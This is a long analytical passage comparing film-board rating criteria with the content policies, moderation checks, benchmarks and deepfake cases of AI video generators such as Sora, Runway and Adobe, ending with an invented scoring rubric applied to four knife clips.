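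Converting between American and British ratings takes more than a table of equivalents. In 2023, BBFC staff compared the two countries' ratings for the board's members, and the minutes (BBFC, 2023) mention the horror films *M3GAN* and *Old*. Both were rated PG-13 in the United States and 15 in Britain, although 12A is supposedly the British equivalent of PG-13. *The King's Speech* was rated more strictly in the United States, where it got an R, than in Britain, where it got a 12A.

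CLEARD can reproduce such differences only if the description includes what caused them. For *The King's Speech*, noting the fifteen F-words is enough to get the American rating right. To get the British rating right, the description must also mention that the king swears because his therapist suggested it. Without that detail, the film would probably get a 15.

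## How video generators' rules and tests handle the same questions

A film student wants a First World War scene in which a medic kneels over a soldier who has just lost a leg. A film board would consider how long the camera stays on the wound, whether the scene treats the injury as a joke, and who is likely to watch. If the student uses a video generator, whether the scene is allowed depends first on the company's usage policy, and these policies differ a good deal.

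Runway makes video generators that film-makers use for storyboards and short films. Its March 2026 policy bans gore and gives dismemberment and exposed bones as examples (Runway, 2026). Under that wording, the student can't generate the scene, however sad it is. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, is more permissive. It tells users not to "glorify graphic violence or gore" in its Generative AI User Guidelines (Adobe, 2026), and a grim scene of a medic at work doesn't do that. OpenAI prohibits using its products for "terrorism or violence" in its *Usage policies* (2026). This plainly covers planning an attack, but it's hard to say whether it covers a war film.

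| Subject | OpenAI | Runway, March 2026 | Adobe, generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | No use for terrorism or violence | No graphic violence, gore or incitement, and no depiction of terrorism | No glorifying of graphic violence or gore |
| Self-harm | No promotion or facilitation | No depiction, facilitation or promotion | No promotion |
| Sexual content | No sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content | No explicit content or adult nudity, and some limits on suggestive content | No pornography or explicit nudity |
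| Minors | No sexualising of children, and no exposing them to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content | No sexualising or abuse of children, and a stricter standard for any clip that depicts a child | No nude or sexualised minors |

OpenAI's and Runway's policies are mostly lists of subjects. Neither makes allowances for a comic tone, a historical setting or an educational purpose. Realism comes up only in OpenAI's rule against using someone's likeness without consent, which covers photorealistic images. OpenAI's wording may be so general because, since October 2025, a single set of policies has covered all its products, including a chatbot, a coding tool and a video generator.

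OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners after reviewing their plans and safeguards. As with Australia's approved cultural institutions, this is little help to a student working alone.

### Showing self-harm and promoting it

Suppose a health charity wants a clip of a teenager showing a school nurse the self-harm injuries on his arm, for an advert that encourages others to get help. OpenAI bans the "promotion or facilitation" of self-harm, and the advert does neither. Runway bans content that "depicts, facilitates, or promotes" self-harm. Read literally, Runway's rule bans the advert as well as videos that urge people to hurt themselves.

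OpenAI had a stricter rule for sharing. Until April 2026 it ran Sora, a product for making clips and browsing other people's. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) said the company could remove content from the feed if it "promotes or depicts" self-harm. The charity might therefore have been able to make its advert with Sora but not to share it there.

The research on *13 Reasons Why* justifies some caution in a feed that teenagers use, but the rule applied to hopeful stories as well as hopeless ones.

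The feed rules also covered glamorisation and imitation. OpenAI could remove "content glorifying depression", promotion of illegal drugs, and dangerous challenges that minors were likely to imitate. The rule on challenges is narrower than the BBFC's test for imitable behaviour. It wouldn't cover a cartoon of a boy hiding in a tumble dryer, which a five-year-old might well copy, because that isn't a challenge.

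### Adobe's grades of violence

Adobe has a separate policy on violence, written mainly for work that people publish on its services. This policy is much closer to a film board's guidelines. Adobe describes context as "paramount" and allows exceptions for documentaries, education, fine art and news.

The policy grades violence and gore separately. Mild violence includes cartoon fights and science-fiction peril. Moderate violence is brief and doesn't dwell on pain or injury, which is close to the BBFC's standard at 12A. Graphic violence shows death or serious injury in detail. The gore scale runs from a little blood to extensive wounds "with an element of realism", whether or not the events are fictional. With two scales, a reviewer can record that a bloodless strangling is very violent but not gory, which a single score would obscure.

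Adobe takes audience into account partly by limiting where content can appear. It bans graphic gore from highly visible areas, such as those without a screen that hides mature content. If someone publishes gore there, Adobe removes it or marks it as private or mature where it can. The same clip can be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another, much as a film can suit adults but not a children's matinee.

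The strictest category, which Adobe never permits, is less well thought out. It covers content that promotes or glorifies violence, which is a judgement about tone, but also any depiction of torture or terrorism, whatever its tone. A painting of a saint's martyrdom is both fine art and a depiction of torture, so a reviewer has to guess whether the exception for fine art or the ban on torture takes priority.

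Adobe defines glorification as representing something as "admirable, especially unjustifiably". The word "especially" leaves open whether a film may present violence as admirable when most people think it justified, such as when a resistance fighter kills a guard to free prisoners. Film boards have trouble with this too, but the BBFC publishes examples, such as *Loro* and *Beautiful Boy*. New examiners can learn from these how the BBFC applies the idea, which is much harder to apply consistently from a definition alone.

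### The viewer's age and the age of the person on screen

Film boards mainly consider the age of the audience, while generator companies also consider the age of the people in the clip. Runway applies a stricter standard when a clip depicts a child, and it bans showing minors taking part in harmful or dangerous acts. Read literally, that ban rules out much of children's fiction. A scene of two sisters escaping from a burning barn might break the rule, though a board could well pass it at PG.

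The stricter standard makes more sense for uploaded photographs, because a violent or suggestive clip can harm a real child even if only adults watch it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that if the software detected a possible minor in an uploaded image, it applied tighter limits to any clip based on that image. OpenAI separately tightened the limits for users who might be under 18.

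OpenAI intended everything in Sora's public feed to suit teenagers, whatever the viewer's age, much as a cinema might decide to show nothing above a 12A. This partly solved the problem of not knowing who was watching, and it avoided the need for warning screens that might have tempted some teenagers. But it also meant adults couldn't use the feed to show each other stronger work.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit exposing minors to graphic violence, but they don't distinguish between ages below 18, so the same rule covers a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. The BBFC's 15 rating exists because many people think the difference between those ages matters. A company can set an age threshold in its software without publishing it, but then parents can't tell what their children may see.

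### Runway accepts sword fights and shootouts

In November 2026, Runway revised its position on fictional violence. *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the company now explicitly accepts the sword fights, shootouts and horror found in mainstream stories, as long as a clip is not designed to cause real-world harm. Runway still bars sexualised minors, non-consensual scenarios, and graphic gore without context.

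The change seems to have been partly a clarification. The policy dated 6 March banned "graphic violence" without defining the term, and it didn't mention sword fights. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' policies, found the same version still in place on 21 October. A bloodless duel was arguably acceptable all along, but a film-maker whose duel was blocked as too violent by Runway's software couldn't point to a sentence in the policy that allowed it. According to gen-ai.news, the revision appears to be a response to film-makers who found the moderation inconsistent or too strict.

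Like the film boards, Runway has moved from objecting to a subject towards considering how a work treats it. The student's war scene is now more likely to be allowed, because the medic and the battlefield may count as context for the gore. However, the revised rule, as reported, does little about glamorisation. A clip in which a handsome gangster tortures a man to upbeat music is designed to entertain, and its maker may not wish to harm anybody, but a board could still object that it makes cruelty attractive.

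Short clips also raise the question of where context should come from. YouTube, which judges videos after they are uploaded, considers whether a title, description or tag shows an intent to shock or disgust viewers. A generator company can use the user's request for the same purpose. A request for a video "as gory as possible, just for laughs" may be better evidence of tone than an eight-second clip, but a user's claim to a serious purpose deserves less trust.

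Runway now also has a more structured way for users to report mistakes, including acceptable clips that it blocked and forbidden ones that it allowed. The reports are useful, but they will over-represent blocked clips, because a film-maker whose duel scene is blocked has a reason to complain, while someone who wanted a forbidden clip and got it does not. If Runway adjusted its software mainly in response to these reports, it would probably make the checks too lenient.

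### How often Sora 2 blocked the wrong videos

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generated video with sound, on 30 September 2025. The Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, but the Sora 2 system card is still useful because it reports both kinds of error for each subject.

Sora 2's input check covered the request and any uploaded image. Its output check covered the frames, a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene. The checks used a reasoning model (an AI model that works through a problem in steps) that OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies.

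Runway also uses both checks, and it checks live video while the user watches. McDowell (2026) explains in *Moderation in Real Time* that a frame can look acceptable by itself but be a problem in the full video. For example, a frame of a smiling man holding a hammer looks harmless, but the next few seconds may show him hitting someone with it.

To test the output check, OpenAI collected thousands of requests from people who were trying to get forbidden videos. It ran the requests through a version of the model without the usual refusals, so that it would produce the unsafe videos too. It then graded the results and measured what share of the unsafe videos the check blocked and what share of the acceptable ones it let through.

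| Subject | Unsafe videos blocked | Acceptable videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |

A check with the same error rates could be wrong about most of the videos it blocks, even though these percentages look high. Suppose people make 10,000 videos and 1 in 100 breaks the rules on violence. The check blocks about 95 of the 100 videos that break the rules, and 297 (3 per cent) of the 9,900 that don't. Only about 24 per cent of the roughly 392 blocked videos therefore break the rules (95.1 / 392.1).

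The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how common violations are. If 1 video in 10 broke the rules, about 78 per cent of blocks would be correct. If 1 in 1,000 did, about 3 per cent would be. If 1 in 100 did, the company would have to reduce wrongful blocks from 3 per cent of acceptable videos to just under 1 per cent for half of its blocks to be correct.

This is an illustration, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of Sora's videos broke the rules, and the test requests were unusually difficult. The acceptable videos in the test were probably close to the limit, because they came from people trying to get violent ones. The check would seldom mistake an ordinary video, such as one of a birthday party, for a violent one, so it probably blocked less than 3 per cent of acceptable videos in everyday use.

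The input check complicates the comparison. If it stops most forbidden requests, fewer violations reach the output check, and a larger share of the output check's blocks will be mistakes. The table also leaves out anyone whose request the input check wrongly refused.

Self-harm has the highest share of unsafe videos blocked and the lowest share of acceptable videos allowed. OpenAI may have used a stricter setting for self-harm than for violence, which would explain both results. That would be a sensible choice, but the check blocked more than 1 in 20 of the acceptable videos about self-harm, and the charity's advert could easily have been one of them.

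Neither the usage policies nor the system card defines "violence and gore", so the 95.10 per cent measures how well the check agreed with OpenAI's graders on a standard that users can't inspect. The student couldn't tell from that figure whether the medic scene would count as unsafe. A reasoning model may well be able to distinguish a sad war scene from a gloating one, but OpenAI reports results only by subject, so the figures don't show how well it did this. OpenAI also acknowledges that some misuse depends too much on context for these safeguards to handle alone, and it used reports from users, along with human reviewers, to help with such cases.

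### What two benchmarks measure

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested generators that animate a starting picture according to a written request. Its benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing AI models, contains 392 picture-and-request pairs in ten categories, including violence, self-harm, sexual content, animal cruelty and misinformation.

One study examined combinations of pictures and text requests that look harmless separately. For example, a photograph of two rival politicians and a request to make two people hug are each innocent, but together they produce a fake video of a political event. Checks that examined only the picture or only the text failed 80 per cent of the time across seven of the ten categories. This is good evidence that an input check should consider the picture and the request together.

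GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored how unsafe each generated video was, based on several frames. Runway's Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest average score, 17.1, and the open-source CogVideoX had the highest, 44.5. Both generators are now old, so these scores are a poor guide to current ones.

A generator can also get a low unsafety score because it can't produce the scene requested, such as a fight. In the violence category, Gen-3 Turbo scored 16.2 for unsafety but only 23.2 for quality, which included whether the video matched the request. CogVideoX scored 64.7 for unsafety and 54.2 for quality. Ma and colleagues report both scores because low unsafety can reflect poor ability, and they found that the safer models tended to follow instructions less well.

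The benchmark's pairs are designed to lead to harmful videos, so it isn't suited to measuring over-refusal. A company could improve its generator's unsafety score by refusing every request that involves a knife, including one for a video of someone chopping vegetables.

None of the ten categories covers tone or purpose. For hate and discrimination, the team chose obvious acts, such as pulling off someone's religious clothing, over subtle cues such as facial expressions. This was practical because the generators they tested had trouble with complicated instructions. But a film examiner often has to decide whether a character is sneering or sympathetic, and a test without such cases can't show whether a generator's safety system can do the same. GPT-4o was also given only frames, without sound, so it couldn't assess whether the music mocked a victim.

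One of the benchmark's examples of illegal activities is a video of blood spreading across the sea after a whale hunt. Ma and colleagues say that circulating such material may encourage crime, but an anti-whaling campaign would use the same footage to discourage hunts. Britain's early censors made the same mistake when they treated depictions of drug-taking as encouragement.

For the other benchmark, from *MJ-VIDEO* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), human annotators graded 5,421 pairs of generated videos, each pair made from the same request. They scored the videos on 28 criteria under five headings: following the request, safety, picture quality, consistency, and bias. They also chose the better video in each pair, both under each heading and overall.

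The safety heading covers illegal activities, politically sensitive topics, and disturbing or offensive material. Most of these categories describe subject matter. "Disturbing" describes the effect on a viewer, but a clip can disturb people whether it presents cruelty as wrong or as entertainment, and a film board would treat the two differently.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether existing AI models could replace the annotators. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classified the safety of individual videos correctly about 84 per cent of the time but never picked the safer video in a pair. The scoring counted ties as wrong, so the model may have given both videos the same score. The results for safety pairs are simple fractions, such as one in six and two in five, which suggests that the comparison used only a few pairs.

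The team then trained its own model to grade videos, so that developers could use its scores to improve their generators. The model gives each video an overall score, which is a weighted average of its scores under the five headings. The weights can vary from video to video. Tong and colleagues suggest, for example, that safety matters most in cartoons and coherence matters more in sports videos. Varying them allows for something like the boards' idea of audience expectation.

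When scores are averaged, good picture quality can make up for unsafe content. In an invented example, one clip scores 0.1 out of 1 for safety and 0.9 under every other heading, while another scores 0.9 for safety and 0.6 for the rest. With equal weights, the unsafe clip averages 0.74 and the safer one 0.66. The safer clip scores higher only if safety has more than about 27 per cent of the weight. Kijkwijzer instead uses the highest age rating a film gets under any heading, so clean language can't offset a brutal stabbing.

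## Where the comparison between a film and a generated clip fails

Adobe already grades violence much as a film board would, so some film criteria clearly work for generated clips. The argument for borrowing them more widely rests on six premises about how boards work:

1. The board judges a finished work.
2. The work contains most of the context needed to judge it.
3. The board knows roughly who will watch it.
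4. An identifiable distributor submits the work and answers for it.
5. If the work does harm, it does so mainly through its viewers.
6. There are few enough works for people to watch them.

None of the six premises is entirely true of generated clips, though some come closer than others. If all six were true, a company could adopt the BBFC's guidelines almost unchanged. But some criteria still apply even when a premise is false. For example, a reviewer can see whether a wound is shown in close-up without knowing who will watch the clip.

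### Judging a video before it is finished

An examiner watches a film to the end before rating it. With most generators, the company can similarly check a finished clip before showing it to the user. It can't do this with live generation, because the user watches the video while the software is still making it.

In September 2026, Runway published its design for checking live video. As McDowell describes it, software first checks the user's request and any uploaded picture or video, faster than usual so that the user doesn't have to wait. As the video plays, the system sends frames to a classifier, which takes less than half a second on average. If the classifier finds forbidden content, the system stops the stream. A final check covers the whole video before the user can download or share it.

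The user may therefore see forbidden content for a moment. Half a second of a cinema film is 12 frames. In Runway's own tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content, but borderline requests sometimes produced a glimpse of nudity before the stream stopped. Runway doesn't report how often this happened.

A live check can detect nudity from a single frame, but tone usually takes longer to judge. Suppose a user generates a live video of a teenager taking cocaine at a glamorous party. *Beautiful Boy* got a 15 because other scenes show the damage that drugs do, but the live check has to stop the video or let it continue before anyone can tell whether such scenes will follow. It can also miss a threat that builds slowly, such as a man following a girl home.

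For an adult watching alone, the final check is mostly what matters, because a half-second glimpse will hardly hurt the person who asked for the video. Checks during streaming matter more if the user is a child, or if someone films the screen with a phone and so gets a copy that never went through the final check. Even so, a company should leave tone and cumulative impact to the final check, and stop a live stream only for content that would be unacceptable whatever came next.

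### How a clip loses its context

Much of a clip's context is outside the picture, in its title, its caption or a label marking it as AI-generated. Anyone who downloads and reposts the clip can leave all of this out and add a false story.

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page posted a 23-second video that appeared to show damaged buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa under the words "Live now" (Meta, *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict*, 2025). The case reached the Oversight Board, which Facebook's owner, Meta, set up to review its moderation decisions. According to the Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the page claimed to be a news source, but the user who posted the video was in the Philippines. The video was very similar to one from TikTok that the news agency Agence France-Presse had identified as AI-generated.

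The post got more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that AI had made the video, but nobody knows how many viewers thought it was real. The harm came from presenting the pictures as news. A film board could well pass the same ruins at PG in a disaster film.

Meta extends a fact-checker's verdict only to identical or nearly identical videos, which may be why the verdict on the TikTok video didn't carry over. The Oversight Board wanted Meta to extend verdicts to a wider range of very similar videos. This would catch more altered copies, but might also catch a news report that shows part of the fake to expose it.

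Companies that make generators try to attach a label that will stay with the clip. OpenAI put a visible moving watermark on videos downloaded from Sora and embedded data about their origin using C2PA, an industry standard. But a user can crop out a watermark, and the embedded data is useful only if the next platform reads it and shows it to viewers. The Oversight Board was concerned by reports that Meta labelled only some of the output of its own AI tools. For other videos, Meta relied mainly on users to say they had used AI.

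Clips can also spread widely despite obvious signs that they are fake. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* describes a video of American immigration officers arresting Walmart workers. One officer wears a patch reading "POICE", and another's legs pass through each other as he walks. OpenAI's rules for what could appear in Sora's own feed didn't apply on Facebook.

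Film excerpts lose their context too, as the BBFC feared would happen with *Straw Dogs*. But a viewer puzzled by an excerpt can usually find the film it came from, while a generated clip may never have been part of a longer story. A reviewer should therefore consider how a stranger would understand the clip without its caption. This standard puts parody at a disadvantage, but the maker of a parody can put the joke or an AI label in the picture itself, where it is harder to remove than a caption.

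### Joining harmless clips together

Someone could make a fake report of a terrorist attack by joining four generated clips: a man carrying a rucksack into a railway station, people running out of the station, smoke above a roof, and a newsreader looking grave. An output check would probably pass each clip on its own, since none contains any violence.

The BBFC can judge cumulative impact because it rates the finished film. A generator company could look for cumulative impact across the clips that one account makes in a day, but this won't work if the user gets each clip from a different company. Only the platform where somebody posts the finished video is sure to have all of it.

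People can combine real and generated material in the same way. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* describes an album that a Facebook user posted in November 2025 about a Labour councillor in Scotland. It contained an apparently AI-generated video of her talking about refugees, a video of a protester whose words also seemed to be fake, and an apparently real photograph of her and other women at a protest. The caption accused her of tax evasion without evidence. The photograph was probably harmless by itself, but it made the fake video easier to believe, and it named the women.

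A video can also mislead without invented speech, so a rule that covers only invented words or actions will miss a lot of misleading editing. In 2024, the Oversight Board considered altered footage of then-President Joe Biden giving his granddaughter an "I voted" sticker. According to AllSides' *Oversight Board orders Meta to label AI-edited videos of politicians* (2024), the board let the video stay up because it didn't show Biden saying or doing anything he hadn't said or done, but the board called Meta's policy "incoherent".

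### An unknown audience and no distributor

A cinema can keep a 12-year-old out of an 18-rated film. A company that runs a video generator may know the age of the person who requested a clip, but it can't control who sees the clip after that person downloads it.

British law makes the BBFC consider everyone who is likely to watch a video. A generator company can also consider who is likely to watch a clip, but the answer is much less useful. If a user can post the clip on any public site, the likely viewers include almost everybody, and a company that set its limits to suit all of them would allow only what the BBFC would rate U (Universal).

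Separate standards for watching and sharing would be more sensible. A company could let an adult watch a gory scene in the app but be stricter about what they can download. Age thresholds would still work in the app and in any feed that the company runs. They wouldn't work for downloaded clips, so the company shouldn't put an 18 label on those.

Rules are harder to enforce without a distributor. A film distributor has a name and an address, has paid for the film, and will need the board's approval for the next one. The people behind the Haifa page had much less to lose. Meta removed the page and disabled three accounts linked to it only after the Oversight Board asked who was running the page. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money from its viewers.

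A generator company could take the distributor's place, since it also has a reputation to protect. It can record who made each clip. It can also suspend users who repeatedly break its rules, as Runway does automatically. But it doesn't control what users write above a clip on Facebook, and a suspended user can go to a competitor.

Rules about conduct carry over best, such as the Dutch system's penalties for companies that misreport a film's content. The Oversight Board argued that Meta could have prevented the harm from the Haifa page by properly enforcing its rules on fake accounts. Reviewers don't have to decide whether a video of ruins is acceptable if they can establish that the "news source" is a fraud.

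### Harm to people who never watch the clip

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames (Oversight Board, *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*). A film board would find little to restrict in this scene. But sexualised deepfakes, AI-made fakes of real people, can damage a person's reputation and mental health regardless of how explicit they look.

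Film boards can usually assume that actors agreed to appear. The Oversight Board thought Meta should instead treat sexualised AI impersonations as "non-consensual by default", according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026). Without that default, private individuals often have to find and report the videos themselves. Meta responded in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* that it was assessing whether the change was feasible.

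Fake videos without sexual content are also a problem. One shows a Scottish councillor saying that refugees are welcome even if they commit rape. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the councillor reported the video to Meta herself, but nobody at the company looked at her report. Meta later decided that the video broke no rules and didn't need an AI label.

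The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video in September 2026. Most members considered it hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. They thought that faking the councillor's words justified only a "High Risk AI" label by itself, and that she had less protection from harassment because she was a public figure. Under the same reasoning, a video of her insulting her own voters would probably have stayed up with a label.

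On the same day, the Oversight Board overruled Meta on a video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. A user had complained that the video was made without the campaigner's consent, to shame her for her health advocacy, according to the Board's *Public Comments Portal*. Meta had a rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults, but Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the rule didn't cover invented conduct. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the Board's co-chairs said people increasingly use deepfakes to harass women and keep them out of public debate.

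Film-makers have always portrayed real people without asking them, and political satire would suffer if politicians had to approve it. In *Loro*, an actor plays Silvio Berlusconi, and the audience knows it. But a generated clip can use a politician's own face and voice, so viewers may think he really said the words.

When OpenAI released Sora 2, it blocked text requests for public figures and allowed videos of real people only if they were users who had agreed to lend their likeness. These limits make consent fairly easy to check, but they also rule out caricature. A better rule would probably allow caricatures of politicians if nobody could mistake them for real footage, while still requiring consent for private individuals and for anything sexual. In the councillor's case, some members of the Oversight Board also wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech.

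### Why an adult rating doesn't help

An 18 rating would not protect the people in these clips. The woman's colleagues and the councillor's voters are adults, and anyone trying to humiliate a campaigner wants adults to see the video.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) found more than 300 such adverts on Facebook and Instagram in 2026, most of which used AI to turn a photograph of a child into sexual imagery. The adverts reached more than 29,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026). One used a real child's photograph to promote an AI app and was aimed specifically at adult men. Keeping children from seeing that advert would not have protected the child in the photograph.

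An adult rating doesn't prevent deception. Knowing that a monster isn't real helps a ten-year-old, but a 40-year-old who sees "Live now" over a burning city has no reason to think it is fiction. Convincing fakes can also make people doubt real footage. The Oversight Board noted that during the 2026 crises in Iran and Venezuela, people claimed both that genuine material was fabricated and that fabricated material was genuine.

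A label remedies deception better than an age limit does, though not completely. It may stop someone from believing that Haifa is in ruins, but it does less for the woman in the dress, because viewers can know a video is fake and still enjoy her humiliation. Film criteria remain useful for judging how violent or sexual a deepfake is, but a low rating shouldn't excuse making one without the person's consent.

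### The child abuse videos on Facebook

Film criteria are much more useful for AI videos that don't seem to depict anyone real. *Facebook Is Hosting Huge Numbers of Horrifying AI-Generated Videos* (Christian, September 2026) described Facebook accounts that repeatedly posted videos of adults beating, burning and starving young children. The children appear to be invented, so the harm would come mainly through the videos' effect on viewers.

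*Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Facebook Videos of Graphic Child Abuse* (Christian, 2026) reports that Meta took down one of the worst accounts while the reporter was working on the story, then reinstated it. The account later vanished again, and Meta didn't explain why it had come back. In October, the reporter sent Meta 19 more accounts, all of which were still up more than 24 hours later. Two days after that, *Meta Won't Say If It Violates Its Policies to Upload AI-Generated Videos* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Meta wouldn't say whether its rules allowed AI videos of sobbing children who beg for likes and follows so that the police won't arrest them.

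The reporters went looking for bad examples, so their articles can't show how common the videos are. The articles are better evidence that Meta lacked a clear standard, because within weeks it removed an account and restored it, and then the account disappeared again.

A ban on showing cruelty to children would be clear, but it would also cover a charity's film about neglect. A film board would consider how a video treats the cruelty. If a clip's only purpose is to show a child suffering, with no story and nothing else about the child, an examiner could object to it for the same reasons as to sadistic violence in a film.

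Tone matters even more in a later case. *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes nearly photorealistic clips of older male coaches touching young female athletes, some of whom look like teenagers. The girls often smile or giggle as though this were normal. Meta first said that the videos didn't break its rules, then reversed its position when the reporter followed up. A reviewer who looks only for injuries or distress would miss the problem, but one who asks whether the clip normalises abuse would count the smiles against it. Some of these clips may also be illegal under laws such as Britain's on lifelike sexual images of children.

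The begging videos are harder to judge by film criteria, because a crying child is acceptable even in many films rated U. The problem is the pressure on viewers, some of them children, to press a button to save somebody who doesn't exist. Cinema audiences have already bought their tickets, so boards have had little reason to write a rule about this.

Reviewers would also do better to judge the whole account, not only each clip. A single clip of a woman slapping a hungry boy could be an excerpt from a serious drama about poverty. If an account has posted dozens of similar clips and nothing else, that explanation becomes implausible. This applies the boards' notion of cumulative impact to everything an account posts instead of to the scenes of one film.

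### More clips than people can watch

If a generator made a million ten-second clips a day, playing them all would take about 2,800 hours, so 400 people watching for seven hours a day could see every clip once. Spending even a minute deciding on each clip would take six times as long as watching it, and the company would need nearly 2,400 more people.

A company can have people grade a random sample of clips, as NICAM does with Dutch ratings. This catches common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If 1 clip in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no violations. To find rare but serious harms, the company has to search where they are more likely, such as among clips that users have reported or a classifier has flagged.

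Volume matters less than it did, because AI models can review clips without getting tired. A model that can follow a whole scene could apply many of the boards' questions about tone to every clip. But somebody still has to supply information that isn't in the clip, such as whether a woman agreed to appear in it or whether a councillor really said what it shows him saying.

The councillor reported the video to Meta and appealed when it stayed up, but no human reviewed it. Six people reported the Haifa video, and no human reviewed that one either. A company that can afford only a few human reviewers should have them start with reports from people who appear in the clips, because those people know something that neither a film examiner nor a classifier could learn from the clip alone.

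## A scoring rubric built from the boards' criteria, worked on four clips

A reviewer with a minute for each clip needs a short list of questions and a rule for turning the answers into a decision. The rubric below adapts the boards' criteria to clips that contain weapons or violence. It is an invented example that no board or company uses and nobody has tested.

### The three stages

At stage one, the reviewer answers two questions that no context can outweigh. A "yes" to either means refusal.

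1. Does the clip sexualise anyone who is, or looks, under 18?
2. Does it show an identifiable real person without their consent, either in a sexual scene or in a way that viewers could take for real footage?

This list has to stay short because a "yes" ends the review before anyone considers how the clip treats its subject. Torture doesn't belong on the list, since a serious film about a martyr may need to show it. The second question requires information from outside the clip, so the company needs a record of who has agreed to appear.

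Even a perfect test result wouldn't prove that a check on these questions is safe. If it caught all 300 violations in a test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes the same point about software that reads invoices and bank statements.

At stage two, the reviewer scores each of six items from 0 to 3. The first five count against the clip, and the sixth counts in its favour.

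| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | No injury | A brief injury with little blood | A wound in clear view | The camera dwells on a wound or on inflicting it |
| Credible realism | Plainly invented | Lifelike, but staged like a drama | Could pass for footage of a real attack | Claims to show a real attack in an actual place |
| Glamorisation | Nothing dangerous looks attractive | Exciting, but remote from viewers' lives | An everyday weapon or its user looks attractive for part of the clip | The whole clip invites admiration for them |
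| Copyable technique | None | A simple act that viewers already know | A method clear enough to try | Step-by-step detail that most viewers don't know |
| Bleak or cruel tone | Light or neutral | Brief threat or sadness | Sustained menace, distress or cruelty | Unrelieved suffering, or pleasure in somebody's pain |
| Mitigating purpose | None visible | Only a caption or slogan | Part of the clip serves it | The whole clip serves it |

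The wording about everyday weapons follows the BBFC's *Guide to Violence*. Realism here means only how likely a stranger is to mistake the clip for footage of a real attack, so a clip of a convincing dragon scores 0.

At stage three, the reviewer applies the strictest outcome that any item calls for.

| Outcome | Scores that lead to it | What users may do |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 or 1 on all of the first five items | Watch, download and post the clip |
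| Adults only | 2 for detail, glamorisation, technique or tone | Adults may watch and download it, and post it where only adults can see it |
| Keep out of public feeds | 2 for realism, or 3 for detail, glamorisation or tone | The adult who made it may watch it in the app, but not post or download it |
| Refuse | 3 for realism or technique, or a "yes" at stage one | Nothing |

A purpose score of 2 or 3 relaxes the outcome by one step if the detail or tone score led to that outcome. It doesn't relax outcomes that came from other items. Viewers can copy a technique from a well-meant video, and a false report deceives people even if its maker had a good reason. In scoring glamorisation, the reviewer has already considered what the clip presents as good, so purpose isn't counted again.

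The cut-offs are policy choices, and a company may need different ones. A company that can't check ages can't use the adults-only outcome, and one that serves young children needs at least one more age group.

### Four clips about knives

Suppose users ask for four ten-second clips:

- **Fantasy duel:** two elves fight with glowing daggers on a castle bridge, and one gets a scratch on the arm.
- **Knife display:** a well-dressed young man on a city street flicks open a folding knife in slow motion, to music, while his friends watch admiringly.
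- **Fake news report:** a "breaking news" banner announces a fatal stabbing in an actual, named town where none has happened, over pictures of police tape and a covered stretcher.
- **Campaign film:** a boy presses his hands against his friend's bleeding stomach. The knife he carried for protection lies beside them, and words across the picture urge viewers not to carry one.

Everyone in the clips is invented, so all four pass stage one.

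| | Fantasy duel | Knife display | Fake news report | Campaign film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Credible realism | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Glamorisation | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copyable technique | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bleak or cruel tone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total of these five | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mitigating purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Outcome | Allow | Keep out of public feeds | Refuse | Allow |

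The duel is the easiest clip, but one score could still change its rating. A reviewer who doubts the BBFC's defence of the blades in *Dune: Part Two* might score the duel 2 for glamorisation. That would make it adults only, much stricter than the film's 12A.

The rubric restricts the knife display, even though nobody gets hurt, because the whole clip invites admiration for a weapon that a teenager could easily get. The person who made the clip is still allowed to watch it, because reviewers often misjudge tone and a parody of such videos might look almost the same.

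The rubric rules out the fake news report because adults could believe it too. Unfortunately, this also stops a director who needs such a bulletin for a thriller. Using an invented town would lower the realism score to 2, but the director still couldn't download the clip. A visible "fiction" label would lower the score to 1 but would probably spoil the shot.

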